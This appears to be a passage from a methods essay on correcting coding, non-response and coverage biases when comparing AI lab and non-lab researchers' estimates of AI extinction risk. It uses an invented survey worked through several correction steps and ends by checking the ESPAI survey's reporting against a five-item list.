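The team has to recode its invitation list as well as its respondents. Suppose 40 of the 200 invited lab researchers hold two posts and are moved to the non-lab group. The response rates are then 24 of 160 for lab researchers and 306 of 2,040 for others, both still 15%. If the team moved only the respondents, the lab response rate would appear to fall to 12% (24 of 200), and someone might mistake the coding error for a real difference in response.

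The next two cases use the original coding and assume that concern doesn't affect response rates outside the labs. If concerned lab staff answer at twice the rate of their unconcerned colleagues, the selection-ratio formula gives a true lab share of 33% and a gap of −7 points. If they answer at half their colleagues' rate, the lab share is 67% and the gap is +27 points.

With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, the lab share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, and the non-lab share anywhere from 6% to 91%. The lowest possible gap is 7.5 − 91, or −83.5 points, and the highest is 92.5 − 6, or +86.5.

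| Assumption | Lab | Non-lab | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as recorded | 50% | 40% | +10 | −9 to +29 |
| Dual affiliates count as non-lab | 46% | 41% | +5 | −15 to +26 |
| Concerned lab staff answer at twice the rate | 33% | 40% | −7 | −24 to +10 |
| Concerned lab staff answer at half the rate | 67% | 40% | +27 | +10 to +44 |
| Recoded, and twice the rate | 30% | 41% | −11 | −28 to +7 |
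| Recoded, and half the rate | 63% | 41% | +22 | +3 to +42 |
| Nothing assumed about non-respondents | 7.5% to 92.5% | 6% to 91% | −83.5 to +86.5 | – |

The intervals for the four selection rows treat the selection ratio as known, so they leave out the largest source of uncertainty in those rows. Two of the intervals exclude zero, so a team that believed fear keeps worried lab staff quiet could report a statistically significant gap, but the significance would come from that assumption rather than from the 30 answers.

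### What a larger survey would fix

Suppose the survey were ten times larger, with the same proportions. The interval for the raw gap would shrink to between +4 and +16, which excludes zero. With the dual affiliates counted as non-lab, it would run from −1 to +12, which includes zero. Whether the team could report a significant difference would then depend on how it coded the dual affiliates.

The central figures in the other rows would not change. If concerned lab staff answered at twice the rate of other lab staff, the best estimate would still be −7 points. Coverage error would not shrink, and the worst-case range would still be 170 points wide. That range would fall to 100 points only if half of each group answered.

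A confidence interval of this kind describes chance error among people like the respondents. Grace and colleagues respect this limit in a figure caption, where they say the interval around their 2023 forecast is narrower because more people answered, which gives greater confidence about the average respondent's views. AI Impacts rates the University College London survey as weaker than its own, partly because the London survey had a low response rate, even though it was 53% larger.

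### Why the order of corrections matters

Recoding the six dual affiliates lowers the raw 10-point gap by 4.7 points, and correcting for a selection ratio of 2 lowers it by 16.7. Subtracting both from 10 gives −11.4, but applying the two corrections together gives −10.8. The results differ because the selection correction works on odds, so the number of points it removes depends on the starting share, which recoding changes.

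An interaction of half a point hardly matters, but it can be larger when the team knows only the error rate and not which people are in the wrong group. Suppose its coders worked from public web pages, and a check suggests that 20% of the people they coded as lab staff work elsewhere and hold typical non-lab views. Assume the non-lab group is coded correctly. The team also believes the selection ratio is 2 among real lab staff.

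- **Coding first.** Removing six typical outsiders from the lab group raises the concerned share among the remaining 24 to 52.5%. The selection correction then lowers it to 35.6%, for a gap of −4.4 points.
- **Selection first.** The selection correction lowers the lab share from 50% to 33.3%, for a gap of −6.7 points. Dividing by 0.8 to undo the coding errors stretches the gap to −8.3.

Correcting random coding errors moves a gap further from zero, so it raises a positive gap but lowers one that the selection correction has already made negative. The coding correction should come first here because the six outsiders never worked at a lab, so the labs' selection ratio didn't apply to them.

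Epidemiologists face the same problem, and their rule is to correct errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* quotes Sander Greenland's version, which is to correct misclassification first, then non-response, then confounding. In a survey of researchers, the sampling list limits who is invited, then people decide whether to answer, then some slant their answers, and finally the team codes their affiliations. The team should therefore correct for coding errors first, then slanted answers, then non-response, then gaps in the list's coverage. Adjusting for background differences, such as the share of safety researchers, comes last, and only if the team wants to isolate the effect of the workplace.

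Here is the invented survey taken through all four steps. For simplicity, only the lab group has shading, selection or coverage errors.

| Step | Assumption | Lab | Non-lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | None | 50% | 40% | +10 |
| Coding | Dual affiliates are non-lab | 45.8% | 40.5% | +5.3 |
| Shading | One of the 13 lab respondents who answered below 10% really believes it is higher | 50% | 40.5% | +9.5 |
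| Non-response | Selection ratio of 1.5 | 40% | 40.5% | −0.5 |
| Coverage | The author lists miss 60% of lab staff, who are 10 points less concerned than those listed | 34% | 40.5% | −6.5 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, and several could just as easily be reversed. If the selection ratio is 0.67 and unlisted staff are 10 points *more* concerned, the same steps give +25.5.

Sometimes the order of corrections isn't clear. For example, a contact at a lab might forward the invitation only to colleagues she expects to answer, which mixes coverage with non-response. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* recommends trying different orders in such cases, or using a model that corrects for all the biases at once.

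Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much joint correction can help. For *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, they simulated 1,000 data sets based on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma, with several biases built in. In the simulated data, breastfeeding cut the risk of asthma roughly in half (a risk ratio of 0.51), but the uncorrected analysis gave an average equivalent to a risk ratio of 0.73. Correcting for any one bias still missed the true effect by about half or more on a log scale, and one of these corrections made breastfeeding look harmful. Correcting for all the biases together gave a risk ratio of about 0.50.

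The simulation's designers chose the strength of each bias, but a survey team has to guess its selection ratio, and a joint model won't correct a bad guess. When Wijesuriya and colleagues applied the same methods to the real study, the joint and separate corrections gave similar answers.

### The result the team can state

The −6.5 figure depends on four guesses, so instead of publishing it as the finding, the team should publish a table of results under different assumptions, along with the selection ratio at which the gap disappears. That ratio is the odds of concern in the lab group divided by the odds in the non-lab group, or (15/15) / (120/180) = 1.5. Counting the dual affiliates as non-lab lowers it to 1.24.

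In a group this small, a ratio of 1.5 amounts to a difference of three people. If lab staff were as concerned as everyone else, and concern had no effect on who answered, the team would expect 12 of the 30 lab respondents to be concerned, but 15 were.

Half of the 30 lab respondents and 40% of the 300 others put the risk at 10% or more, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −9 to +29). The gap is 5 points if we count lab respondents who also hold university posts as non-lab. The 10-point gap would disappear if concerned lab staff were 1.5 times as likely to answer as their unconcerned colleagues and there were no such difference among non-lab researchers. We can't tell from these answers which group is more worried.

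Each part of that summary rests on something the team has to report:

1. **The sampling frame for each group**, including who is missing from it.
2. **Invitations and answers for each group**, after recoding both.
3. **The coding rule**, with the result under at least one reasonable alternative.
4. **An interval for the difference**, not just one for each group.
5. **The selection ratio at which the finding reverses.** If the gap is statistically significant, the team should also give the ratio at which it stops being so. In the survey ten times larger, that is only about 1.2.

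### The list applied to ESPAI

Grace and colleagues present the equal medians for industry and academia in ESPAI only as one of several checks on their overall result, so it would be unfair to expect a full analysis. They report only the first of the five items in full.

| Item | What the 2023 paper reports |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Yes: authors at six named venues in 2022, with counts of names and addresses |
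| Invitations and answers per group | Partly: totals for the whole survey, and industry's relative share among respondents and non-respondents |
| Coding rule and an alternative | Partly: public data for the check on non-respondents, but no stated rule for the medians and no alternative |
| Interval for the difference | No |
| Selection ratio at which the finding reverses | No |

Grace and colleagues say that most of the demographic factors they checked had no statistically significant association with respondents' views on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out. Workplace was among the characteristics they collected. But a lack of significance doesn't show how large a difference could be, as an interval would. The 10-point gap in the invented survey isn't significant either, and its interval includes a gap of 29 points.

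We can estimate roughly how wide the missing interval would be. We assume, as before, that 18.3% of respondents work in industry, and that about 47% of each group gave at least 10% on the general extinction question. If the comparison uses everyone who answered that question, it covers about 242 people in industry and 1,079 others, and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. If it uses only the looked-up sample, which includes about 32 people in industry, the margin is about 19 points. Only the first comparison would be fairly good evidence that the groups are similar.

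When a comparison finds no difference, there is no gap to reverse, so the fifth item should instead be how large a difference unequal selection could hide. If 47% of respondents in both groups gave at least 10%, but the selection ratio were 1.5 in industry and 1 in academia, the true figure would be 37% in industry and 47% in academia, a difference of 10 points.

If the posted data include workplace, anyone could easily fill some of the gaps in the table by calculating the group sizes, the share of each group giving at least 10%, and an interval for the difference between those shares. The number of invitations per group would be harder to find, because someone would have to look up where a larger sample of the invited authors worked in October 2023.
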